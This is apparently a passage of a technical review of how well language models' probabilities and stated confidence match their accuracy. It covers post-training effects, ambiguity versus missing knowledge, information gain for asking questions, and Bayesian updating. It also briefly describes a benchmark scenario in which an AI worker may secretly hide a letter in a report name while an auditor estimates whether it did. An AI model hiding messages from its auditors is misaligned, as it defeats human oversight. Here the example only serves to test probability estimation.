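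The other step concerns which adjustments are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so to lower the total probability of "Paris" answers, it must start by changing the probability of the first token. But an answer that begins "It's" might go on to name Paris or Rome, so the model needs to predict, at each point in the text, how likely it is to end up with its top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities given these predictions. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that training would learn it.

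Together, these steps suggest the conjecture that a base model is calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it does not know which answer is correct. If the conjecture holds, base models that answer directly should usually be calibrated. Models trained on rewards or preferences may not be, because that training no longer minimises log loss. Chain-of-thought reasoning should also make calibration worse, since a model that has to work out an answer usually cannot predict it beforehand.

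### What the experiments found

The team ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts selected to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Five examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, with chain-of-thought reasoning. For each question the team drew 50 samples at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning.

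Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they answered in phrases or in sentences. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, because the less accurate ones were correspondingly less confident.

Many post-trained models were overconfident. One comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and the fine-tuned version after direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The preference-trained version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since fine-tuning on examples still minimises log loss and preference training does not. But the comparison covers only one family of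 models, and other forms of post-training may behave differently.

Chain-of-thought reasoning made even base models poorly calibrated on mathematics, and they became underconfident. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of samples on every problem, and the rest are scattered over many different mistakes. Its most common answer is then right on almost every problem, but its confidence is only 60%. A system that abstains below 90% confidence would decline to answer problems it would have gotten right. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition mathematics, so no single correction would fix both.

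Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the conjectured condition more directly. They took five Qwen2.5 base models and trained a small add-on for each to produce the distribution of the model's final answers to GSM8K problems without reasoning first. They repeated this for all three answer styles, giving fifteen cases. Where the add-on succeeded, the original model was generally well calibrated. The add-on clearly failed in the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model answering in sentences. These results support the conjecture but don't settle it, because they cover only one family of models and one set of questions.

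A developer relying on these results should keep the temperature at 1. A lower temperature makes the most likely answer appear more often in the samples without making it right more often. The questions should also resemble the training data. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A prompt that lists twelve replies from a guessing game and asks for the animal may also be unlike the training data, and none of the four question sets has that form.

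### How post-training changes confidence

People mostly use post-trained models in a chat format, so either the training or the format could cause the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the two separately, using multiple-choice questions and six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The base models had an average error of 0.06. After instruction tuning, the error was 0.19 without the chat format and 0.22 with it, so most of the increase came from the training.

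The size of the effect varied widely. The largest Llama model's error rose from 0.06 to 0.11, while the smallest Gemma model's rose from 0.06 to 0.42. So although post-trained models are overconfident on average, that average can't be used to correct a particular model.

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found that the kind of training also determines when a model's confidence is informative. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, and trained it further on mathematics in three ways, each applied separately: supervised training on a stronger model's correct solutions, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, and distillation, in which the stronger model supplies a target for every token the model being trained writes. They measured confidence by how concentrated the token probabilities were.

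They checked whether this confidence, measured before the model began reasoning, was higher on the problems it went on to solve. After the reasoning, they compared a majority vote over all the sampled solutions with a vote among only the most confident tenth.

| Further training | AUROC of confidence before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of the most confident tenth |
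|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the model trained by reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.32, which is worse than chance. It tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. After reasoning, it was the only one of the four models for which selecting confident solutions helped much. A system that decides before reasoning whether to ask for more information would therefore be using this model's confidence when it is misleading.

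These are token-based scores rather than probabilities of answers, but broader comparisons also show that no measure works equally well in every setting. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 ways of measuring uncertainty on trivia, mathematics and code, and found that how well they worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Larger models also produced lower uncertainty estimates, which is appropriate only to the extent that they are right more often.

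Some researchers try to recover the calibration that post-training loses. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to recalibrate its post-trained version. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead changes the training, using a reward that combines each sampled answer's correctness with its agreement with the other samples. This is meant to reshape the distribution of answers, whereas most earlier methods train a model to report its confidence.

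### Confidence stated in words

Sampling dozens of answers takes a lot of compute, and many companies do not release token probabilities. Asking the model how confident it is takes less compute and does not require those probabilities. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues does not cover such statements, because a stated "70%" is text the model generates and need not match how often it would repeat the answer.

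ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for an answer and a percentage on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random with a stated 25% scores 0.1875.

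Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the fifteen models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting the true chance of being right. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, so recent models can also score badly. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so more reasoning helped only up to a point. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score does not by itself show that the percentages are right. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was underconfident on all four types of question.

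Newer models still differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. On questions that required an agent to find evidence, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90–100%, about 98% on average, but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. A system that answers only when the stated confidence is above 95% will still give most of GPT-5.6-sol's wrong answers.

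The gap can be much larger when a model forecasts its own success on hard problems. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They excluded 13, mostly because the problem was already solved or badly stated. The average forecast for the other 87 was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model settled nine (10%).

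The model's forecasts still gave some indication of which problems it would settle. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70, and the AUROC was 0.71. The ranking could therefore help someone with limited computing time choose which problems to try first, but the percentages themselves were unreliable. The study tested forecasts of work not yet done, on problems the model chose itself, so the same gap between forecasts and results may not appear when a model rates an answer it has already given.

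A stated percentage also depends on who appears to have given the answer, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers either as their own or as the user's. The models' average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the method of asking, when the answers appeared as their own. Presenting an answer as the user's is therefore enough to reduce overconfidence.

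### What calibration of the top answer leaves out

Even a model with perfectly calibrated confidence may not supply the entropies needed to calculate expected information gain (EIG). If it gives "penguin" 70% and "ostrich" 30%, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If it gives "penguin" 70% and thirty other birds 1% each, the entropy is 2.35 bits. Confidence in the top answer is 70% in both cases, so a test of confidence calibration does not distinguish them.

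The difference matters as soon as the questioner rules out the top answer. Suppose the model gives the first distribution but the second is correct. The system asks "Is it a penguin?" and the reply is "no". It now has one hypothesis left, so it calculates an entropy of zero and guesses "ostrich". Under the second distribution, thirty birds are still equally likely, so the entropy is 4.91 bits and the guess is right one time in thirty.

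Trusting the entropy requires full calibration, which means that whenever the model gives a particular distribution, such as 70% penguin, 20% ostrich and 10% emu, the correct answers occur in those proportions. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is too much to expect. Their theorem extends to full calibration, but training would have to rule out a set of adjustments too large for a model to learn. With many classes, even testing for full calibration takes too much computation. They expect some intermediate properties to hold, but leave those to later work.

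Calibration is also an average over a set of questions, so it guarantees nothing about any one of them. Good calibration on the original questions may not hold after even a small change to them. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added one sentence about a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical exam questions where it should not have affected the answer. On open-ended versions, the sentence "The patient identifies as homosexual" lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, from 69.3%. Its confidence, which they computed from semantic entropy, fell by only 2.3 points, and its Brier score got 5% worse. In one case the model switched from the correct explanation of a patient's kidney failure to an HIV-related one that nothing in the description supported, and its confidence stayed high.

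### Tests against known probabilities

We can check whether a model gives an outcome the right probability when a known random process produces that outcome. A real question has one correct answer, so we can't check whether 70% was the right probability for it. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip coins, roll dice and draw cards. The models always gave possible results, but their probabilities for those results were far off. Both gave "heads" a probability of nearly 100%, even when the prompt specified a fair coin.

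A model may be good at estimating the chance of heads, but a system that simulates replies needs it to produce coin flips, which is a different task. In the earlier example, the answerer tosses a coin to say whether an animal would rather drink tea than coffee. If the model simulates a near-certain "yes" for the penguin and the dolphin and a near-certain "no" for the eagle and the horse, the question appears to have an EIG of 1 bit when its true EIG is zero.

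*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three artificial worlds in which every case has an exact probability. In one, a model reads a memo about a scientific paper and estimates the chance that the paper will be accepted. In another, it estimates the chance that a company will default on its debts. Each outcome follows from a fixed rule, but the memo leaves out some of the facts the rule uses. *ProbabilityBench* calculates the exact probability by adding up the probabilities of every combination of missing facts that fits the memo, then finding what share of that total leads to acceptance or default.

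The third world gives a small example of the calculation. An AI worker files a report under a random 16-letter name. Half of the time, it replaces one letter of the name with a secret letter, at a position that depends on the type of report. An auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters, and sees one of those eight at that position. This was certain to happen if the worker hid the secret, and had a probability of 8/26 if it didn't. The probability that the worker hid the secret is therefore 1/(1 + 8/26), or 76%.

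The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the exact probability p and the model's estimate q, averaged over cases:

KL = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The score is zero only when the model's estimate, q, equals the true probability, p. An estimate of 95% when the true probability is 86% gives a penalty of 0.08 bits. Because the score compares q with p case by case, a model cannot do well just by making estimates that are right on average.

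Each of sixteen models was given 25 labelled examples before estimating. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest error on paper acceptance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. More examples did not always help. On paper acceptance, the error of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.29 bits with no examples to 0.59 with fifty. A model that ignored the memos and always answered 24.1%, the overall acceptance rate in that world, would be perfectly calibrated and have an error of 0.52 bits, so Luna's estimates with fifty examples were on average worse than this constant guess.

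For a system that asks yes-or-no questions, this kind of test is more relevant than a test of free-form answers, because the second form of EIG needs the probability of "yes" under each hypothesis. But the artificial worlds are a demanding case because a model has to learn their rules from a few examples, whereas it can use what it already knows to estimate whether a horse counts as a strong swimmer.

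### Entropy of long texts

Other research tests entropy directly. A model is entropy-calibrated if the average entropy of the texts it generates equals its average log loss on texts that people wrote. The entropy is the average log loss the model would have on those texts if its probabilities were correct.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured models' log loss on human text and the entropy of their predictions as they continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss per token stayed about the same or fell slightly as the human text went on, while entropy per token kept rising in the text the models wrote. The base models were therefore too uncertain, and became more so as the text got longer.

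Their explanation is that a model occasionally generates a token that was rare in its training data. That token becomes part of the context, which makes the next prediction less reliable, and errors build up. A larger model helps less when the data has more rare items. Cao and colleagues analyse this effect using the number of items seen exactly once, which is also the basis of the Good–Turing estimate. Prose has a longer tail of rare items than code, and making a model ten times larger reduced the measured calibration error by only about 11% on prose, but by about half on code.

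Instruction tuning lowers the entropy, which helps explain why chat models can write long, coherent texts. But it also raises the log loss on human text, and in the largest models it left the entropy too low. Lowering the temperature has a similar trade-off. Cao and colleagues prove that one can in principle correct the entropy without raising the log loss, but their procedure takes far too much computation to use.

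These entropies are over strings, so much of the error may concern wording rather than content, and we can't infer from them how wrong the entropy over a set of diagnoses would be. They do give a reason to ask a model for the diagnosis alone instead of extracting it from a long report, because by the end of the report the probabilities depend on everything the model has already written. This is hard to do with a reasoning model, which reaches its diagnosis by writing a long text.

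## Does disagreement among answers show what the model does not know?

Many systems treat disagreement among sampled answers as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. But a model may also give different answers because the question is ambiguous or has several correct answers.

"Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one correct answer, insulin, so a model that names a different hormone in each sample does not know the answer. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" is ambiguous, because Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A request to name a desert animal has many correct answers, so a model that names a different one each time may know them all.

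*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty measures, separates three causes of disagreement among answers because each calls for a different response. If the system lacks knowledge, it should look the answer up or abstain. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask what the user meant. If many answers are correct, it can give one of them. The entropy of the sampled answers may be the same in all three cases.

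### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish two types of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that no available information can remove.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what information is available. Liang and colleagues give the example of two classes that overlap on one measured feature but may separate once a second is added. If two species of bird weigh the same but differ in colour, for instance, weighing a bird leaves uncertainty about its species that looking at it would remove. In the same way, a system that must answer at once cannot reduce its uncertainty about which *Jungle Book* film the user means, but a system that can ask needs only one reply to remove it. Liang and colleagues cite Michael Kirchhof and colleagues, who argue that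 the standard definitions "directly contradict each other" when a model can interact with a user.

The formula for expected information gain (EIG) draws the boundary for one particular question. Rearranging its second form gives

H[p(y;x)] = E H[p(y|θ;x)] + EIG(x)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the reply. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which would remain even for someone who knew the hidden animal. The EIG is the epistemic part. In the earlier game, the reply to the tea and coffee question had 1 bit of uncertainty, all aleatoric, while the reply to the hooves question had 0.81 bits, all epistemic.

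Researchers use the same formula to split a model's uncertainty about its answers, with the model's parameters in place of the hidden animal. The epistemic part measures how much the answers depend on which plausible set of parameters the model has. Language models have too many parameters for this to be practical, so some studies compare a few different models instead.

### The same wrong answer every time

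Agreement among the samples does not show that the model knows the answer. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model gives the same wrong answer to a question five times. All five samples fall into one semantic class, so the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for a question whose answer the model knows well. The paper reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong in some sets of questions.

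Ma and colleagues propose using logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. The conversion preserves only the differences between scores. With two possible tokens, logits of 12 and 9 give probabilities of 95% and 5%, and so do logits of 5 and 2. Earlier research on other models had found higher logits for inputs that resembled the training data, so Ma and colleagues average the logits of the tokens in the sampled answers and treat a low average as a sign of uncertainty.

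They tested this with two models on English and Chinese questions. On questions where all the samples agreed, semantic entropy was always zero, so its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance. Using the logits raised the AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.67, but a system that relied on them would still accept many wrong answers. The signal also may not carry over to another model, because adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so training does not directly determine the overall level of the logits.

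### The same question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* uses 539 sets of three related questions to compare the three causes fairly. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked and edited them. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one is ambiguous because it lacks a necessary detail. For example, a clear question might name three football tournaments and ask which club was the first to win them all, while the ambiguous version says only "those tournaments". GPT-5 was poor at writing ambiguous questions, so people had to edit 218 of its 592 drafts and reject another 26.

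The study tested sixteen uncertainty measures on five models. It scored each measure by discarding the most uncertain answers first and checking how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improved. A score of 0 means the measure did no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means all the wrong answers were discarded before any correct ones. On an ambiguous question, any definite answer counted as wrong, because the model should have asked for clarification.

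These are the average scores for four of the measures:

| Measure | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density (how much of the samples' probability is close in meaning to the main answer) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
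| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

On average, all sixteen measures did worse when uncertainty had a cause other than missing knowledge, but they failed in opposite directions. Questions with several correct answers inflate the measured uncertainty. If a model knows eight desert animals and names each with probability 1/8, the entropy is 3 bits even though every answer is right.

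Ambiguity has the opposite effect because the models usually chose one interpretation of an ambiguous question and kept to it. Their uncertainty on these questions was lower than on clear questions they got wrong, but still usually higher than on clear questions they got right. GPT-4.1 answered 511 of the 539 clear questions correctly, so nearly all of its "wrong" answers in the mixed set were to ambiguous questions. Semantic entropy separated the "wrong" answers from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.715.

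Three of the models never asked for clarification, and the other two did so for 0.7% and 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. But the prompt required a one-sentence reply with only the answer, so the models might ask more often under other instructions.

Having several correct answers affected some models more than others. Four of the sixteen measures did slightly better on these questions for Llama-3.1-8B, and seven did for Qwen-2.5-14B. The study suggests that smaller models may know only one of the correct answers and keep repeating it. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.743 to 0.237. If the explanation is right, knowing more correct answers can make a model look less reliable. A smaller test with the newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same decline when the three types of question were combined.

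### What the distribution of answers cannot show

A better measure of disagreement would not solve this problem. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that the distribution of a model's answers does not contain enough information to separate the causes. They compare the model's distribution, p, with the true distribution of correct answers, p*, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

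total = H[p*] + KL(p*‖p)

The aleatoric part is H[p*], which is zero if only one answer is correct. The epistemic part is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the true distribution and the model's.

When there is one correct answer, the epistemic uncertainty is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to that answer. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if no answer has a probability above 30%, the correct one can't either, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 1.74 bits. Low entropy is a weaker guarantee of low epistemic uncertainty, because the model may be confidently wrong. Tomov and colleagues show that such errors must be rare if the model has a low average loss and is often confident.

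These guarantees fail when several answers may be correct. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between two drugs. If both are correct and equally common, the model's distribution matches the true one and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If only one is correct, the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. The model's answers are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can distinguish the two. The proof shows that for any model distribution over K answers, one possible true distribution gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero and another gives at least log₂ K bits.

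Comparing several models has a similar weakness. If three models each give a different answer with certainty, their disagreement is as high as possible, but the average of their distributions is exactly right if all three answers are correct and equally common.

To test the measures, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They estimated these for 468 questions in a set called MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA* by counting how often Wikipedia stated each answer. For a question asking for one essential component of the fire triangle, they found 31 statements for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%. They then checked how often each measure correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover six models, or two three-model ensembles in the middle row:

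| Measure | TriviaQA (one correct answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear classifier reading internal states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The near-chance results partly reflect how the study defines epistemic uncertainty. A model that always answers "oxygen" never gets the fire question wrong, but its distribution is far from the one in Wikipedia, so it counts as highly uncertain. That matters for a system that needs the full range of answers, but not for one that needs a single correct answer. When *Why Don't You Know?* marked answers as right or wrong instead, the measures also did worse on questions with several correct answers, but they stayed above chance on average. The proof does not depend on the Wikipedia counts.

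### Estimating ambiguity separately

The proof applies only to methods that use a model's answers to the original question. Asking the model further questions provides more information. Input clarification ensembling, for example, generates several clarified versions of the question and samples answers to each.

Suppose a model splits its answers about the snake evenly between Holloway and Johansson, so the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives a single answer once the question names the film, the whole bit came from ambiguity. If it still splits its answers evenly for each film, the whole bit came from missing knowledge. The EIG formula divides entropy in the same way, with the possible films as the hypotheses.

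The snake example comes from *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the right response also depends on which films the model knows. The paper distinguishes world ambiguity, which covers every correct answer the question allows, from model ambiguity, which covers only the correct answers the model can give. Its method, CircleClar, asks the model several times for all plausible answers. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question several times. CircleClar keeps an answer only if the model reliably returns to it. It abstains if no answers remain, gives the answer if one remains, and asks for clarification if more than one remains.

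They tested how well the remaining answers matched the correct ones each model could give. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the correct answers and adds few wrong ones. On 1,000 ambiguous questions, CircleClar raised the F1 score of Qwen3-30B to 46%, from 25% when the model simply listed all plausible answers once. For the stronger GPT-5.5, the improvement was only from 47% to 49%, and CircleClar recovered the exact set of answers for just 20% of the questions. (Errors in the reference answers probably lowered these scores.)

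The number of remaining answers was also the best overall guide to whether a question was ambiguous for the model. Most other methods were close to chance at this, although they had done well in earlier tests of world ambiguity. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues report in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* that earlier prompting methods performed about as well as random guessing even on world ambiguity.

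Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer can pass their check if the model gives it consistently. Their rule also ignores interpretations the model can't answer. Under this rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film answers "Scarlett Johansson", even if the user meant the 1967 film. That may be reasonable for a system that has only the model's knowledge, but one that can search the web should ask which film the user means and then look up the answer.

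In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) use an estimate of ambiguity to predict errors. They train one small network to estimate the probability that a question is ambiguous. Two others predict errors from uncertainty measures, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. The system averages the two error predictions, weighted by the estimated probability of ambiguity. A second version adjusts a single error prediction instead.

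One example is a question about the number of levels in Pac-Man, which has two accepted answers: 256 in total, or 21 before the difficulty stops increasing. A predictor using semantic entropy alone predicted a 73.8% chance of error, while the second version of the paper's method predicted 0.0%. But an answer counts as correct here if it matches either interpretation, so a low predicted chance of error does not mean the system has identified which one the user wanted.

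On the 0-to-1 score used in *Why Don't You Know?*, the first version raised semantic entropy's score from 0.421 to 0.513 for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA. Surprisingly, human labels of ambiguity raised it only to 0.471 when they replaced the estimates. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Or the ambiguity estimate may carry other information about likely errors. On TriviaQA, it raised the score of one weak uncertainty measure from 0.204 to 0.568, while the reference labels gave no improvement. When the system already had all six uncertainty measures, the ambiguity estimate added at most 0.026 on either dataset. The ambiguity estimates were only modestly accurate, with AUROCs of 0.69–0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA.

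In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) also argue that measures based on outputs often confuse ambiguity with missing knowledge. They look for the source of the uncertainty in the input instead.

### Signals from inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called hidden states, which it uses to predict the next token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right or a question is ambiguous. Training a probe requires labelled examples and access to the model's hidden states.

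Hidden states add a little information about errors beyond what sampled answers provide. Liang and colleagues trained probes on the meanings of twenty sampled answers, then added token probabilities and hidden states. The additions raised the AUROC for predicting correct answers by 0.003 to 0.043, from baselines of 0.87–0.92, across three models and two sets of open-ended questions. Hidden states helped most with confident but wrong answers, where semantic entropy is least useful.

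Hidden states can reveal more about ambiguity than semantic entropy does, but not consistently. With Llama-3.1-8B, Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that hidden states alone detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.71–0.73 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, where a language model had supplied the ambiguity labels, hidden states did no better than semantic entropy, with AUROCs of 0.54–0.56. The weak results of Tomov and colleagues' probes do not contradict the AmbigQA results, because those probes had to predict how far the model's answer distribution was from the one in Wikipedia, which is harder than detecting that a question is ambiguous.

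### Which uncertainty a question can reduce

A question to the user helps only if the reply can reduce the uncertainty. The entropy of the sampled answers does not indicate whether it can:

| Request | Sampled answers | Entropy | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice of the snake, when the model knows both films | Holloway 50%, Johansson 50% | 1 bit | Asking which film the user means |
| Missing hormone in type 1 diabetes | Insulin 50%, cortisol 50% | 1 bit | Looking up the answer |
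| One princess in the film *Frozen* | Elsa 50%, Anna 50% | 1 bit | Nothing, since both are correct |
| Voice of the snake, when the model knows only the 2016 film | Johansson 100% | 0 bits | Asking which film the user means, then looking up the answer if necessary |

A system that asks the user a question whenever the entropy exceeds half a bit would ask in the first three cases, although only the first question would help. It would not ask in the fourth case, where the user may have meant the other film.

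Calculating EIG over what the user might mean, instead of over the model's answers, prevents the two useless questions. The user doesn't know which hormone is missing and has no particular princess in mind, so no reply would reduce the uncertainty. In the first case, "Which film do you mean?" still has an EIG of 1 bit if the two films are equally likely.

The calculation does not fix the fourth case. If the model's only hypothesis is the 2016 film, every question about the user's meaning has an EIG of zero. The system needs some other way to find the 1967 film, such as searching for other versions before calculating EIG.

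## Do the model's beliefs stay consistent as answers come in?

A model's beliefs are the probabilities it gives to the hypotheses. When the model asks questions, it has to update these beliefs after every answer, starting from the previous ones. Bayes' rule specifies exactly how to do this, but a language model may not follow it.

### Bayes' rule and the prompt

Bayes' rule multiplies the current probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the reply under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

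p(θ|y;x) = p(θ) p(y|θ;x) / p(y;x)

Suppose an animal is equally likely to be a penguin or a horse, and the question is "Does it live somewhere cold?" The probability of "yes" is 0.9 for the penguin and 0.3 for the horse. After a "yes", multiplying these by the prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.15, so the penguin's probability rises to 75%. After a "no", the products are 0.05 and 0.35, so the penguin's probability falls to 12.5%.

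The order of the replies should not matter if each depends only on the hypothesis, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. A hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the replies. The average belief after a reply, weighted by the probability of each reply, must equal the belief before it. Here "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and would raise the probability of the penguin to 75%, while "no" would lower it to 12.5%. The average is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%, the same as before asking. Someone who expects, on average, to be more confident in the penguin after asking should already be more confident in it.

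A language model doesn't normally do this multiplication. The system puts the earlier questions and replies in the prompt, and the model predicts the text that comes next, such as the name of an animal. This is called in-context updating. Training may have taught the model to approximate Bayes' rule, but nothing guarantees that it did.

Choudhury and colleagues suggest two reasons why in-context updating is hard in guessing games. First, good questions each reveal a different kind of fact, and the model has to reconcile them all. Second, the answer is often specific to one user, whereas examples in a prompt seem to help mainly by showing the model which familiar task to perform.

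### Two values for one question

If a model does not follow Bayes' rule, the value of a question can depend on the order of prompting. Suppose a system first names each animal and gets the model's probability of "yes", which is 0.9 for the penguin and 0.3 for the horse. The entropy of the reply is 0.97 bits, and it would average 0.68 bits for someone who knew the animal. The expected information gain (EIG) is the difference, which is 0.30 bits when computed from unrounded values.

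The system then gives the same model each possible reply and records its probabilities for the animals. The model puts 95% on the penguin after a "yes" and 95% on the horse after a "no". Either reply would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so the question is now worth 0.71 bits. If another question is worth 0.5 bits, the system would ask that one under the first calculation but this one under the second.

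No single joint distribution fits both sets of numbers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6, the average belief in the penguin after the reply would be 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%, not 50%. For the average to be 50%, the probability of "yes" would have to be 0.5 overall, 0.95 for the penguin and 0.05 for the horse. Choudhury and colleagues call the first order the prior–likelihood pairing and the second the data–estimation pairing. Using only one pairing avoids mixing incompatible numbers, but does not show that its numbers are right.

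### Missing people and contradicted replies

Choudhury and colleagues give two examples of what can go wrong when a model updates its beliefs in context. In the first, they drew 200 separate guesses at a hidden famous person after two questions and replies. They told the model to pick a random person who fitted the replies and to avoid defaulting to the most famous, but the guesses were concentrated on a few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. A system that calculated EIG from these guesses would choose questions to separate those few people and ignore everyone else who fitted.

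In the second example, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the person was male and often associated with civil rights or social justice. Its fifteen guesses still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Under Bayes' rule, the first reply should have left both women with almost no probability. These are single examples, so they do not show how often either error occurs.

The practical effect was large for the models tested, though. Choudhury and colleagues compared their full method, which discards guesses that contradict earlier replies, with a version that used the model's in-context beliefs unchanged. GPT-4o's success rate on animals was 93% with the full method and 25% with the unchanged beliefs. On celebrities, it fell from 86% to 52%. Contradictions may not explain the whole drop, because the full method also prompts the model for varied guesses and weights the remaining ones equally.

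### Martingale tests

We can test a model's updating without knowing the right answers, because its average beliefs should not drift when no new information arrives. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the models of the time for this property.

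Falck and colleagues illustrate this with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company wants to decide whether to stop the trial early, so it uses a language model to generate the missing 50 results one at a time. These generated results contain no new information about the drug. If the model's average prediction for patient 100 differs from its prediction for patient 51, its own output has changed its forecast. The researchers call this "introspective hallucination".

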